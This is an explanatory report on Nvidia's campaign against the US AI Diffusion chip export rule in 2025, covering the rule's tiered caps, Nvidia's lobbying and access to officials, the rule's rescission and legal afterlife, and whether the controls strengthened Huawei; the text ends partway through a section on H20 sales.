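# Nvidia's Campaign Against the Biden AI Diffusion Export Rule, January to May 2025

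## What would the AI Diffusion rule have done, and what did Nvidia stand to lose?

The AI Diffusion rule was a United States export regulation that would have limited how many advanced artificial-intelligence chips most countries could buy between 2025 and 2027. The outgoing Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies had until 15 May to comply, but they never had to, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule and BIS told its officials not to enforce it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden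 Exits* (2025).

Nvidia, a Californian chip designer, had more at stake than any other company. Its graphics processing units, or GPUs, began as hardware for video games, and AI developers now install them by the thousand in data centres to train and run their models. The rule's limits are usually expressed in terms of one of these chips, the H100.

### Controls on China, and a rule for everyone else

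By January 2025 the United States had been restricting AI chip exports for more than two years. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to China. In October 2023 it changed the technical thresholds and extended the controls to other countries of concern. It also required a licence for sales anywhere to companies with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS imposed these controls because it believed even a small number of advanced chips could help these countries' armed forces and intelligence services.

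The Diffusion rule kept the existing controls on China and a few other countries and added a limit on large quantities going to nearly everyone else. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a shift from simple restrictions on a few countries to a framework governing who could import chips, how many, and where they could install them. The China controls outlived the rule. BIS loosened them in January 2026 with a Federal Register notice that moved some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*.

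The rule applied to countries beyond China partly because of diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer or country barred from having them. BIS cited press and other public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where no licence was needed, but it did not estimate how many chips had been obtained this way. With a worldwide licence requirement, the government would at least have known who was buying large numbers of chips and where they were going.

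The other reason was to control where the biggest data centres were built. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips working together for months, so a government that controls where these clusters are built has some control over where the strongest models are developed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was to keep "the frontier of AI" in the United States and close allies while other countries still got the hardware they needed (Dangor, 2025, *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*). In *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) infer that the rule was also meant to tie other countries to American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips, chiefly Huawei's, to offer an alternative.

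### How the chip controls worked

BIS's general rule would have required a licence for every export of an advanced AI chip, to any country. This included chips made abroad with American technology, such as Nvidia's chips shipped from Taiwan. Exemptions then removed much of this requirement. One exemption let private companies move chips between countries for manufacture and storage without using up anyone's quota, which protected the supply chain that turns bare chips into finished servers.

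The rule based all its limits on total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The worldwide requirement applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they achieved that performance in a small enough area. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China under the earlier controls, fell below these thresholds and did not count towards any cap.

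The rule mostly exempted consumer graphics cards, although some are powerful enough to cross the threshold. BIS extended an existing exemption, which had covered only certain countries, to every country outside the arms-embargoed group. The exemption excluded only chips that met the threshold and had been "designed or marketed" for data centres. A shop in Warsaw or Mexico City could have kept importing gaming cards without a licence or notice to BIS. The cards would not have counted against a country's cap, because BIS planned to count only licensed chips. Sellers of such cards to China still had to notify BIS 25 days ahead.

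The rule treated data-centre chips differently depending on the country. Lawyers and analysts soon described the groups of countries as three tiers, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists the members of each.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Sales there were almost unrestricted. The White House fact sheet said no restrictions applied, but buyers had to sign a one-time commitment not to pass the chips on to barred users or rent an outsider enough computing power to train a frontier model. A buyer's headquarters mattered as well as its location, so the London branch of a Saudi company would have needed a licence.

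Tier 3 covered Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would continue to refuse license applications for exports to these places by default.

All other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, were in Tier 2. The rule split the European Union's single market by putting Poland in Tier 2 but not Germany. Almost all of the rule's complexity was in Tier 2, because buyers there had several ways to get chips.

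The simplest way to get chips without a licence, and without using up any of the country's cap, was to buy no more than 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. BIS combined the purchases of all companies under the same ultimate parent, so a large group could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

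Above that level, a buyer without trusted status needed a licence, and the country cap applied. BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until the country's total reached 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, then refuse any more. India and Iceland had the same cap. Chips imported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country were subtracted from the total. Each application had to include a purchase order or firm contract, so nobody could reserve part of the cap on speculation.

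A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security, but Goujon and colleagues found no way in the rule for a country to qualify for Tier 1.

The largest quantities would have gone to validated end users, companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance under security conditions covering a data centre's ownership, staffing, cyber security and supply chains. BIS confirmed in its questions and answers on the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that chips for these companies would not count against the country cap.

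A company based in Tier 1, such as an American cloud provider, could apply for "universal" status. One approval would let it build data centers in any country outside Tier 3, but it could place no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country and no more than 25% across all of Tier 2. An American company would have had to keep at least half in the United States.

"National" status was open to companies based anywhere outside Tier 3. Goujon and colleagues name G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Singtel of Singapore as likely candidates. The status applied to one country at a time, and the limit rose each quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. The White House equated the top figure to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. BIS set the schedule to keep each company about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed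 to train the most advanced models. Several companies could hold this status in the same country, each with its own full allowance.

The often-repeated figure of 50,000 chips per country therefore understates what a Tier 2 country could have had. The cap limited unvetted buyers, and BIS wrote that it wanted to push them into applying for approval. The system's strictness would have depended on how quickly BIS approved companies and how many it rejected, but the rule did not last long enough for either to become clear.

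The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. The control applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Three orders under the rule

If the official limit of 5.064 billion TPP equals 320,000 H100s, each chip counts for 15,825 TPP. The country cap of 790 million TPP is then about 49,900 H100s, usually rounded to 50,000.

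Under the rule, a university in Brazil could have bought 500 H100s without a licence, because the order's 7.9 million TPP is well inside the yearly exemption. The university would have certified that it had not used up its allowance, and the exporter would have notified BIS before shipping the chips.

A national cloud company in the same country wants 20,000 chips, or 316.5 million TPP, far above the exemption. Without trusted status, the company needs a licence, and its order uses 40% of the country's three-year cap, leaving room for only one more order of that size. With national validated status, it can import all 20,000 at once, because the limit for that status was already 40,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025, and the order does not count against the country cap.

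A data centre with 100,000 H100s comes to 1.58 billion TPP, twice the ordinary cap. Even the doubled cap would fall short by about a hundred chips, and by more if anyone else in the country had bought chips under licence. A national validated end user could reach that size in the last quarter of 2025. An American cloud provider with universal status could build it only if the 100,000 chips made up no more than 7% of its worldwide total, which would require a fleet equal to at least 1.4 million H100s, and very few companies were close to that.

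The White House said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders would fall under the 1,700-chip exemption, and that the rule improved on existing procedure for those orders. This is plausible, particularly for countries where the 2023 controls already required a licence for every order. But the fact sheet gave no numbers, and a count of orders is a poor guide to the number of chips, which Nvidia's business depended on. If fifty universities each ordered 1,000 chips and one cloud company ordered 50,000, about 98% of the orders would be exempt, but only half of the chips would be.

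According to the same fact sheet, the rule followed ten months of engagement with industry, foreign governments and members of Congress from both parties. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took legal effect on 13 January, and only then opened a formal public comment period, which ran until 15 May.

### What Nvidia had at stake

By the method Nvidia used at the time, 53% of its revenue in the financial year that ended on 26 January 2025 came from outside the United States, according to the Game Industry Library's summary of the company's annual report. The summary also notes that Nvidia named the Diffusion rule among its main risks. Nvidia later began sorting sales by the location of its customers' headquarters, which lowered the foreign share for the same year to 41%. The table in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, taken from a later Nvidia filing, divides the year's revenue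 of $130.5 billion as follows.

| Customer's headquarters | Revenue, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77.5 | 59% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 25.0 | 19% |
| Taiwan | 23.6 | 18% |
| All other countries | 4.4 | 3% |

In January 2025 Dangor, citing Reuters, put China's share of Nvidia's sales at 17%, but little of that depended on the Diffusion rule. Earlier controls already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and the H20 was too weak to fall under the new limits. Nvidia's heavy losses in China that spring came from a separate measure. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that H20 exports to China now needed a licence. In its next quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments, and said it had been unable to ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter.

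The Diffusion rule threatened Nvidia's business in Tier 2 countries, but Nvidia's accounts do not sort customers by tier. The last row of the table includes every direct customer based in a Tier 2 country, along with customers from Japan, Germany and most other allies. Direct sales to Tier 2 companies were therefore at most 3% of revenue, and probably much less.

Nvidia had more at stake than this suggests. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), lists server makers and distributors among its direct customers, so a sale booked to a Taiwanese manufacturer may end up in a data centre in the Gulf. American cloud companies count as American customers wherever they build, and the limits of 7%, 25% and 50% applied to them. Microsoft and Oracle had also lobbied against the rule. However, a sale refused in one country was not always lost, because a cloud company that could not expand in Malaysia might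 buy the same chips for Texas. No public figure gives the net effect.

Most of what Nvidia stood to lose was future growth. Its revenue had more than doubled in a year, from $60.9 billion, while the country cap would have stayed fixed for three years. The cap limited total computing power, not the number of chips, so each more powerful generation would have used it up faster. A country entitled to 50,000 H100s could have bought only 25,000 of a chip twice as powerful, and Nvidia had just launched the H100's successors, the Blackwell line.

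## How did Nvidia fight the rule, and did its campaign end it?

Nvidia opposed the rule before the government announced it. Bloomberg reported the plan on 8 January 2025, and the company immediately responded that restricting exports to most of the world would threaten economic growth without reducing misuse (Hawkins and Leonard, *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push*, 2025). The next day, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, emailed journalists a sharper comment. He said the plan was disguised as an "anti-China move", warned that the country cap would push the world to other technologies, and urged Biden not to pre-empt Trump (Business Recorder, *Nvidia criticizes reported Biden plan for AI chip export curbs*, 2025).

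HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions* quotes that comment in full. In it, Finkle also called AI "mainstream computing", as essential as electricity. Much of Nvidia's case depended on this description, because a limit on everyday computers sounds much harder to justify on security grounds than a limit on specialised chips for enormous data centres. Finkle used "mainstream" five times in the longer statement that followed on 13 January.

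### Finkle's statement of 13 January

Finkle published Nvidia's statement on the company's blog the day the administration announced the rule. He called the rule "misguided" and a "regulatory morass", and made three claims that can be checked against the rule's text and history.

Nvidia's first complaint was that officials had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review". This is partly fair. BIS invited formal comments only after the rule had taken effect, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, also complained of a rushed process without meaningful input from industry. But the White House pointed to ten months of consultation, and Reuters had published details in December. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule before it came out, so it knew a good deal about what was coming, even if it had not seen all 200 pages.

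The complaint about legislative review is weaker. In 2018 Congress gave the president authority over these exports, to be exercised mainly through the Commerce Department. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject them, but Congress does not have to approve each rule first.

Finkle's second claim was that the rule would control technology already widely available in gaming PCs. He had a point in that gaming cards and data-centre chips share much of their technology. But the claim was misleading, because a reader could easily have concluded that Washington was about to ration gaming computers, when the rule exempted consumer graphics cards.

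The third claim was that the rule would "do nothing" for American security. Finkle offered little support for it beyond the point about gaming hardware. Critics could reasonably argue that the security gain was too small to justify the rule, or that better enforcement of existing controls would have achieved as much. The claim that the rule would do nothing is harder to defend, because the worldwide licence requirement would at least have made diversion easier to spot. In November 2026 the Trump administration itself imposed licence requirements on five countries that had been in Tier 2 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), citing the risk of diversion. That decision supports licensing in particular places, but not the caps or the inclusion of countries such as Switzerland.

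Finkle aimed the rest of the statement at the incoming administration. He credited Trump's first term with laying the foundation for America's strength in AI and looked forward to "a return" to such policies, without mentioning that Trump had also restricted technology sales to China. Biden had a week left in office and compliance was not due until May, so Trump would make the decision that mattered to Nvidia.

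The tone was new for Nvidia. Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*, notes that the company had usually left policy fights to trade associations. A month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declined to criticise new Biden controls on chipmaking equipment and told an interviewer that dealings with the administration had been "great".

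### The lobbying

Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2025), a quarterly disclosure of its federal lobbying, lists "Interim Final Rule (IFR) 00636" among the subjects for January to March. This is the AI Diffusion rule, which the Federal Register published as document 2025-00636. Finkle signed the report on 25 April.

Under the same heading, Finkle listed the Senate, the House of Representatives, the Commerce and Treasury departments, and three White House bodies: the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The report names two lobbyists, Finkle and Stewart Barber. Barber had worked for the US Trade Representative and then in the White House during Trump's first term, leaving in January 2021.

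Nvidia spent $940,000 on lobbying that quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative, which tracks such filings, and Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). A year earlier it had paid two outside firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, so its spending rose almost sixfold. The campaign group Issue One calculated in *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes, Big Tech’s lobbying* that spending rose 388% in the first half of the year, to $1.6 million. The two comparisons are consistent, since two firms at $80,000 a quarter would have cost $320,000 over the first half of 2024.

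Not all of the $940,000 went toward fighting the Diffusion rule. Finkle reported lobbying in five areas, including energy and workforce policy, and did not break down the cost by area. The quarter also included Biden's last 20 days in office.

The $940,000 Nvidia spent on lobbying was also a small sum for a company of its size. At the previous year's rate of sales, Nvidia took in that much in less than four minutes. Microsoft spent $5.2 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, more than three times as much as Nvidia. Axios remarked that Nvidia was winning in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. Nvidia's lobbying budget therefore does not explain any unusual influence it may have had.

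### Huang's access to officials

Huang could meet people whom few lobbyists could, though the filing did not list him as a lobbyist. In early January, before he had an invitation, he said he would be "delighted" to visit Trump and expected the new administration to regulate less, according to The Edge Malaysia.

Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January. Nvidia said they had discussed semiconductors and AI policy, which could have included the Diffusion rule, but neither side gave details.

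In early April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported that the administration then shelved a plan to restrict the H20. The report did not concern the Diffusion rule, though the dinner is often cited as proof of Huang's influence. Any reprieve was brief, since the H20 licence requirement came on 9 April.

Huang spoke publicly about the wider rules on 30 April, while visiting Washington for a meeting of technology leaders and legislators. He wanted the administration to "accelerate the diffusion" of American AI technology around the world, according to *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports* (King and Hordern, 2025). He was using a word from the name of Biden's rule to argue against it. Huang also told reporters that he was not sure what "the new diffusion rule" would be. Two weeks before the rescission,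 he was expecting a replacement but either did not know what it would contain or did not want to discuss it.

The next day Huang met in closed session with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls. Unnamed sources told Reuters that they discussed Huawei's progress in AI chips. Nvidia said the meeting was about AI as national infrastructure and investment in American manufacturing.

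In these meetings, Nvidia was able to put its case to President Trump and the relevant committee while the administration was deciding what to do. We cannot tell from the meetings alone what Trump or the committee's members thought of that case. The only decision known to have closely followed a meeting, the H20 licence requirement, went against the company.

### Why the administration dropped the rule

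BIS said in early May that it would replace the rule. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the agency called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something much simpler. The main reasons BIS gave in its 13 May announcement were that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

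The first two reasons closely resemble Finkle's statement. This is weak evidence of Nvidia's influence, because almost every opponent of the rule made the same points and a Republican administration was already inclined to dislike regulation. The third reason was the complaint of foreign governments. The European Commission had publicly objected in January to a system that split EU member states between tiers, and Finkle had not mentioned diplomatic relations.

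Several technology trade groups, including TechNet, also opposed the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking equipment, had written to Biden to object, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025). The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, argued that the rule would hand the world market to competitors. In April a group of Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule.

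Nvidia may have contributed to some of this opposition, since it often works through trade associations. But the cloud companies had their own reasons to object, because the rule would have limited where they could build. Law firms' later accounts do not single out Nvidia. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, for example, refers to pushback from American allies and leaders of the AI industry.

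Nvidia had an ally in the White House in David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, who was probably more important than any single trade group. Sacks argued that the United States would win the AI race by getting the rest of the world to build on American technology, and he criticised the Diffusion rule for obstructing this. Huang made the same argument, but it is hard to tell how much he persuaded Sacks and how much Sacks already agreed with him.

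The timing suggests that chip deals in the Gulf contributed to the rule's end. Trump and Huang were both in Riyadh on 13 May, the day the administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, with 18,000 of its newest chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years. On 15 May, the rule's compliance date, Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the announcement of a giant data-centre campus. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

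Even if each of those chips were no more powerful than an H100, one year's supply would be ten times the three-year country cap. The rule would still have allowed large sales to validated end users, but only after BIS had approved each company. A president who wanted to announce large deals in person that week had an obvious reason to remove the rule first. The deals served both Nvidia and Trump, so it is difficult to separate Nvidia's influence from Trump's own aims.

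Trump could have kept the rule. In January Goldman pointed out that he might prove as hawkish as Biden on chips, or might keep the licences as leverage in trade talks. Nvidia's campaign may have helped to prevent either outcome. But the rule would probably have been rescinded, or at least lost its caps, without Nvidia's efforts, because Sacks opposed it, allies were complaining, most of the industry was hostile and the Gulf deals were ready. Nvidia was the loudest opponent and had the most direct access to Trump, so it very likely strengthened the case for rescission, but no public evidence shows that it decided the matter.

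In July 2025, after the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, Huang told reporters in Beijing that he had not changed Trump's mind on chip exports. His denial came two months after the rescission of the Diffusion rule and concerned a different restriction, so it is weak evidence about his influence on that decision. Huang also had good reason not to boast of influence over a president.

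### The rule's legal afterlife

The 13 May announcement did not repeal the rule. BIS needed to publish a new regulation to do that, and it had issued only a press release. BIS "announced" the rescission in one version of the release and "initiated" it in the other.

In November 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to examine the announcement. Commerce replied that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained on the books. In its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO agreed that the Diffusion rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that a blanket promise not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted this one to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS had not done so. Finkle's complaint about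 missing legislative review therefore applies better to how the administration suspended the rule than to the rule itself.

The decision did not make BIS start enforcing the rule, but it left exporters relying on a press release to ignore a regulation that was still law. Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation.

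BIS had by then tried once to finalize the rescission. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described the planned rule as a partial rescission together with a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology. The blog reports finding no explanation for the withdrawal.

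BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, by publishing *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It removed the worldwide licence requirement and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the control on model weights. It kept the rule's exemption for moving chips between countries during manufacture and the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

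The new rule has no country caps and mainly targets rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, so a Chinese company could use a foreign data centre to access chips it could not legally import, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

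The separate licence requirement for the five countries with a high risk of diversion does not depend on who rents the chips. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia without the 7% limit it would have faced under the Diffusion rule, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence. The requirement does not apply to Poland and Switzerland, whose chip imports the Diffusion rule would have capped.

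In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. Nvidia had lobbied both bodies over the old rule. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the 2018 export control law to act without prior notice and comment. Biden's administration had used the same procedure. The new rule is already in force, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment on it.

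## Did the controls cost America the market and strengthen Huawei?

Nvidia's most serious argument against the Diffusion rule was that it would help China. Finkle had warned in January 2025 that a cap on American chips would push the world to other technologies. King and Hordern report that on 30 April Huang told reporters in Washington that China was "right behind us" in AI and singled out Huawei, the telecoms company whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

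He made the case at greater length on 21 May, eight days after the administration announced the rescission, at a press conference in Taipei. His remarks there, transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*, add up to an argument in four steps:

1. Buyers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips do not give up on AI. They use "the second best", which in practice often means Huawei's.
2. The sales, and the government support that comes with them, pay for better Ascend chips.
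3. Developers write programs for the chips they have. They now mostly use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and they favour whichever system has the most users. Each developer who moves to Huawei's software makes it more attractive to the next.
4. American companies lose the sales and eventually stop setting the world standard.

Huang cared most about the developers. He said half of the world's AI researchers were in China and called it "a gift to us" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its successful open model on Nvidia's chips.

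Almost all of Huang's evidence came from China, where the Diffusion rule changed little. His best-known line, that export control "was a failure", came at the end of an answer about the H20 and the older China controls. A Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs*, reported it as an attack on the Diffusion rule. The confusion is understandable, because Huang also said that the assumptions behind the Diffusion rule had proved "fundamentally flawed". He seems to have meant the assumption that other countries could buy only from America, since he praised Trump for seeing that American companies were not the only suppliers.

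### What the fall from 95% to 50% can prove

Huang said in Taipei that Nvidia had held nearly 95% of the Chinese market when Biden took office and now held 50%, with Chinese technology making up the rest. The Diffusion rule cannot have caused any of that fall, because it left the China controls unchanged and BIS never enforced it. The fall happened under a much stricter policy, which barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. It is evidence against the Diffusion rule only if Brazil or Malaysia would have responded to a limit on quantity as China responded to a ban.

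Even as evidence about China, the figure is rough. Huang gave no source for it and did not say whether he was counting revenue, chips or computing power. A company with 95% of a market usually loses some of it once serious competitors appear, so the controls may not explain the whole drop. A falling share of a fast-growing market can still mean high sales. Nvidia took in $25 billion from customers based in China in the year to January 2025, after more than two years of controls, although Huang complained that it had to sell them weaker chips at lower prices.

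Independent estimates do support the general claim that Nvidia's position in China is weakening. The brokerage Bernstein puts Nvidia level with Huawei in 2025 and far behind it in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the Taipei research firm TrendForce also expects foreign suppliers to keep losing ground.

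| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, May 2025 | Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, not further defined | 50% | none |
| Huang, October 2025 | The same, after H20 sales had dried up | 0% | none |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market | about 40% | about 8% |
| TrendForce | The share of all foreign suppliers, including Nvidia's rival AMD, in China's AI server market | 34% | 21% |

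Bernstein's 2025 figure for Nvidia alone is higher than TrendForce's for all foreign companies. One likely reason is that TrendForce counts the chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves, which made up 20% of the market that year. Without those chips, TrendForce's foreign share would be 42.5%, close to Bernstein's figure. The 2026 forecasts are too far apart for this to explain the difference. Smuggled chips make any such estimate more uncertain.

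Huang's figure of zero comes from an October 2025 interview in which he said Nvidia was "100% out of China" (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). It describes new sales at the time, whereas the two firms estimated the whole year, including the months before April when Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely. Huang blamed "whatever policy we implemented" for the entire fall from 95%. But by his own numbers, Nvidia still had half the market when Biden's term ended, and it lost the rest after the Trump administration restricted the H20 and Beijing discouraged companies from buying it.

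In China, buyers who could not get Nvidia's best chips turned to Huawei, as Huang said. Bernstein expects Huawei to have about half of the market there in 2026.

It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. China was trying to replace foreign chips well before October 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set targets for doing so, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. ABC News dates the rush towards self-sufficiency to 2019, when Washington cut Huawei off from some advanced chips and chipmaking machinery. This history only partly rebuts Huang's argument, because the 2019 measures were also American restrictions. The controls probably accelerated a policy that Beijing already had. They gave companies such as Alibaba a commercial reason to buy Ascend chips, which those companies had largely lacked before 2022 because they could get better chips from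 Nvidia.

### Could Huawei have supplied the rest of the world?

The Diffusion rule mainly limited sales to third countries, so Nvidia's case against it depended on what Huawei could have sold there. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in January 2025 that the limits would lead buyers to look for other suppliers. Buyers might do so even if Nvidia's chips remained better. A government planning a national data centre wants to know that it can expand in three years, and a supplier whose sales depend on Washington's permission cannot promise that. The government might buy some of Huawei's Ascend chips to have a second source.

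In 2025, however, Huawei had very few AI chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told a House hearing in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and other estimates were higher. The Financial Times had reported in February that Huawei planned to make 400,000, three-quarters of them an older model. It also reported that only about 40% of the newest chips, the Ascend 910C, worked when they came off the production line, although that was double the rate of a year before.

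The 910C was also weaker than Nvidia's chips. It runs language models at an estimated 60% to 70% of the H100's speed, according to Hart (2026) in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*. The estimate is loose, but it allows a rough calculation. If every Ascend chip made in 2025 had reached 70% of an H100, Kessler's 200,000 would have equalled 140,000 H100s, or less than three country caps. The planned 400,000 would have equalled 280,000 H100s, or less than six caps, and Tier 2 had more than a hundred countries.

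Most of those countries would never have reached their caps, so Huawei would not have had to supply them all. Shortages would have arisen in the few places that wanted enormous data centres and could not get their companies approved, but Huawei was least able to supply these customers. The preliminary agreement for the United Arab Emirates alone covered 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, more than Huawei's entire output by either estimate.

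Foreign buyers also faced a legal risk. In May 2025 the Trump administration warned companies against using advanced Chinese chips, including the Ascend line, and Beijing protested, BNN Bloomberg reported. A data-centre company that relied on American suppliers for anything else had good reason to take the warning seriously.

By late 2026 Huawei was making better chips and more of them, but limited production capacity kept it from meeting demand in China. DeepSeek was planning to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is nearly as many chips as Kessler thought Huawei could make in all of 2025. Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. It was exploring sales in Malaysia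 and Egypt. But it planned hardly any exports, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026).

The shortage arose partly because separate American controls cut Huawei off from the best chipmaking equipment and from the latest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The ban on Nvidia's best chips gave Huawei customers, while the controls on equipment and memory limited how many it could supply. Huang's argument leaves out this second effect. When a company can already sell every chip it makes, an extra customer in Brazil does not immediately lead to more chips. The customer may still help Huawei by bidding up prices and giving it more money to invest, but new factories take years to build, and the equipment controls make building them harder.

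Analysts disagree about how good the newest Ascend chips are. ABC News cites industry analysts who consider the 950 series roughly comparable, by some measures, to Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Reuters reported in November that Chinese chips had yet to match some of the H200's capabilities, especially for training and in combination with Nvidia's software (published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Both assessments could be right, since a chip can match a competitor's arithmetic speed and still be harder to use.

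Chinese developers' choice of chips fits that mixed picture. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but ran more of them on Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times. Huang's prediction about developers was therefore coming true first for running models, which is technically easier to move to other chips, and more slowly for training, where Nvidia's software is a bigger advantage.

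Goujon and colleagues at the Rhodium Group inferred that the Diffusion rule was meant to tie other countries to American infrastructure. If they were right, the Biden administration was assuming that buyers who disliked the conditions would have nowhere else to go. That assumption was sound for 2025, and Huawei's shortage suggests that it largely held through 2026.

It might not have held until the caps expired at the end of 2027. Huawei says that each new generation of Ascend will double the computing power of the last. It plans to sell the next, the 960, in 2027, and has brought the training version forward by three quarters (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Beijing also backs a campaign to export Chinese AI technology and could send some chips abroad before meeting demand at home. A few thousand chips would make little difference in China but could equip a small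 country's main data centre. Huang was wrong to treat Huawei as a ready replacement for Nvidia in 2025, but a fixed three-year cap would have been riskier in its last year than in its first.

### What happened when Washington eased the China controls

The controls on China test Huang's argument better than the Diffusion rule does, because Washington tightened them and then partly loosened them. If American policy was all that kept Nvidia out of the Chinese market, its sales there should have recovered after that.

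When the Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company told investors to expect a $5.5 billion charge, according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). The actual charge was $4.5 billion, and Huang put the lost revenue at about $15 billion. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the quarter that ended in July, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of the earnings call.

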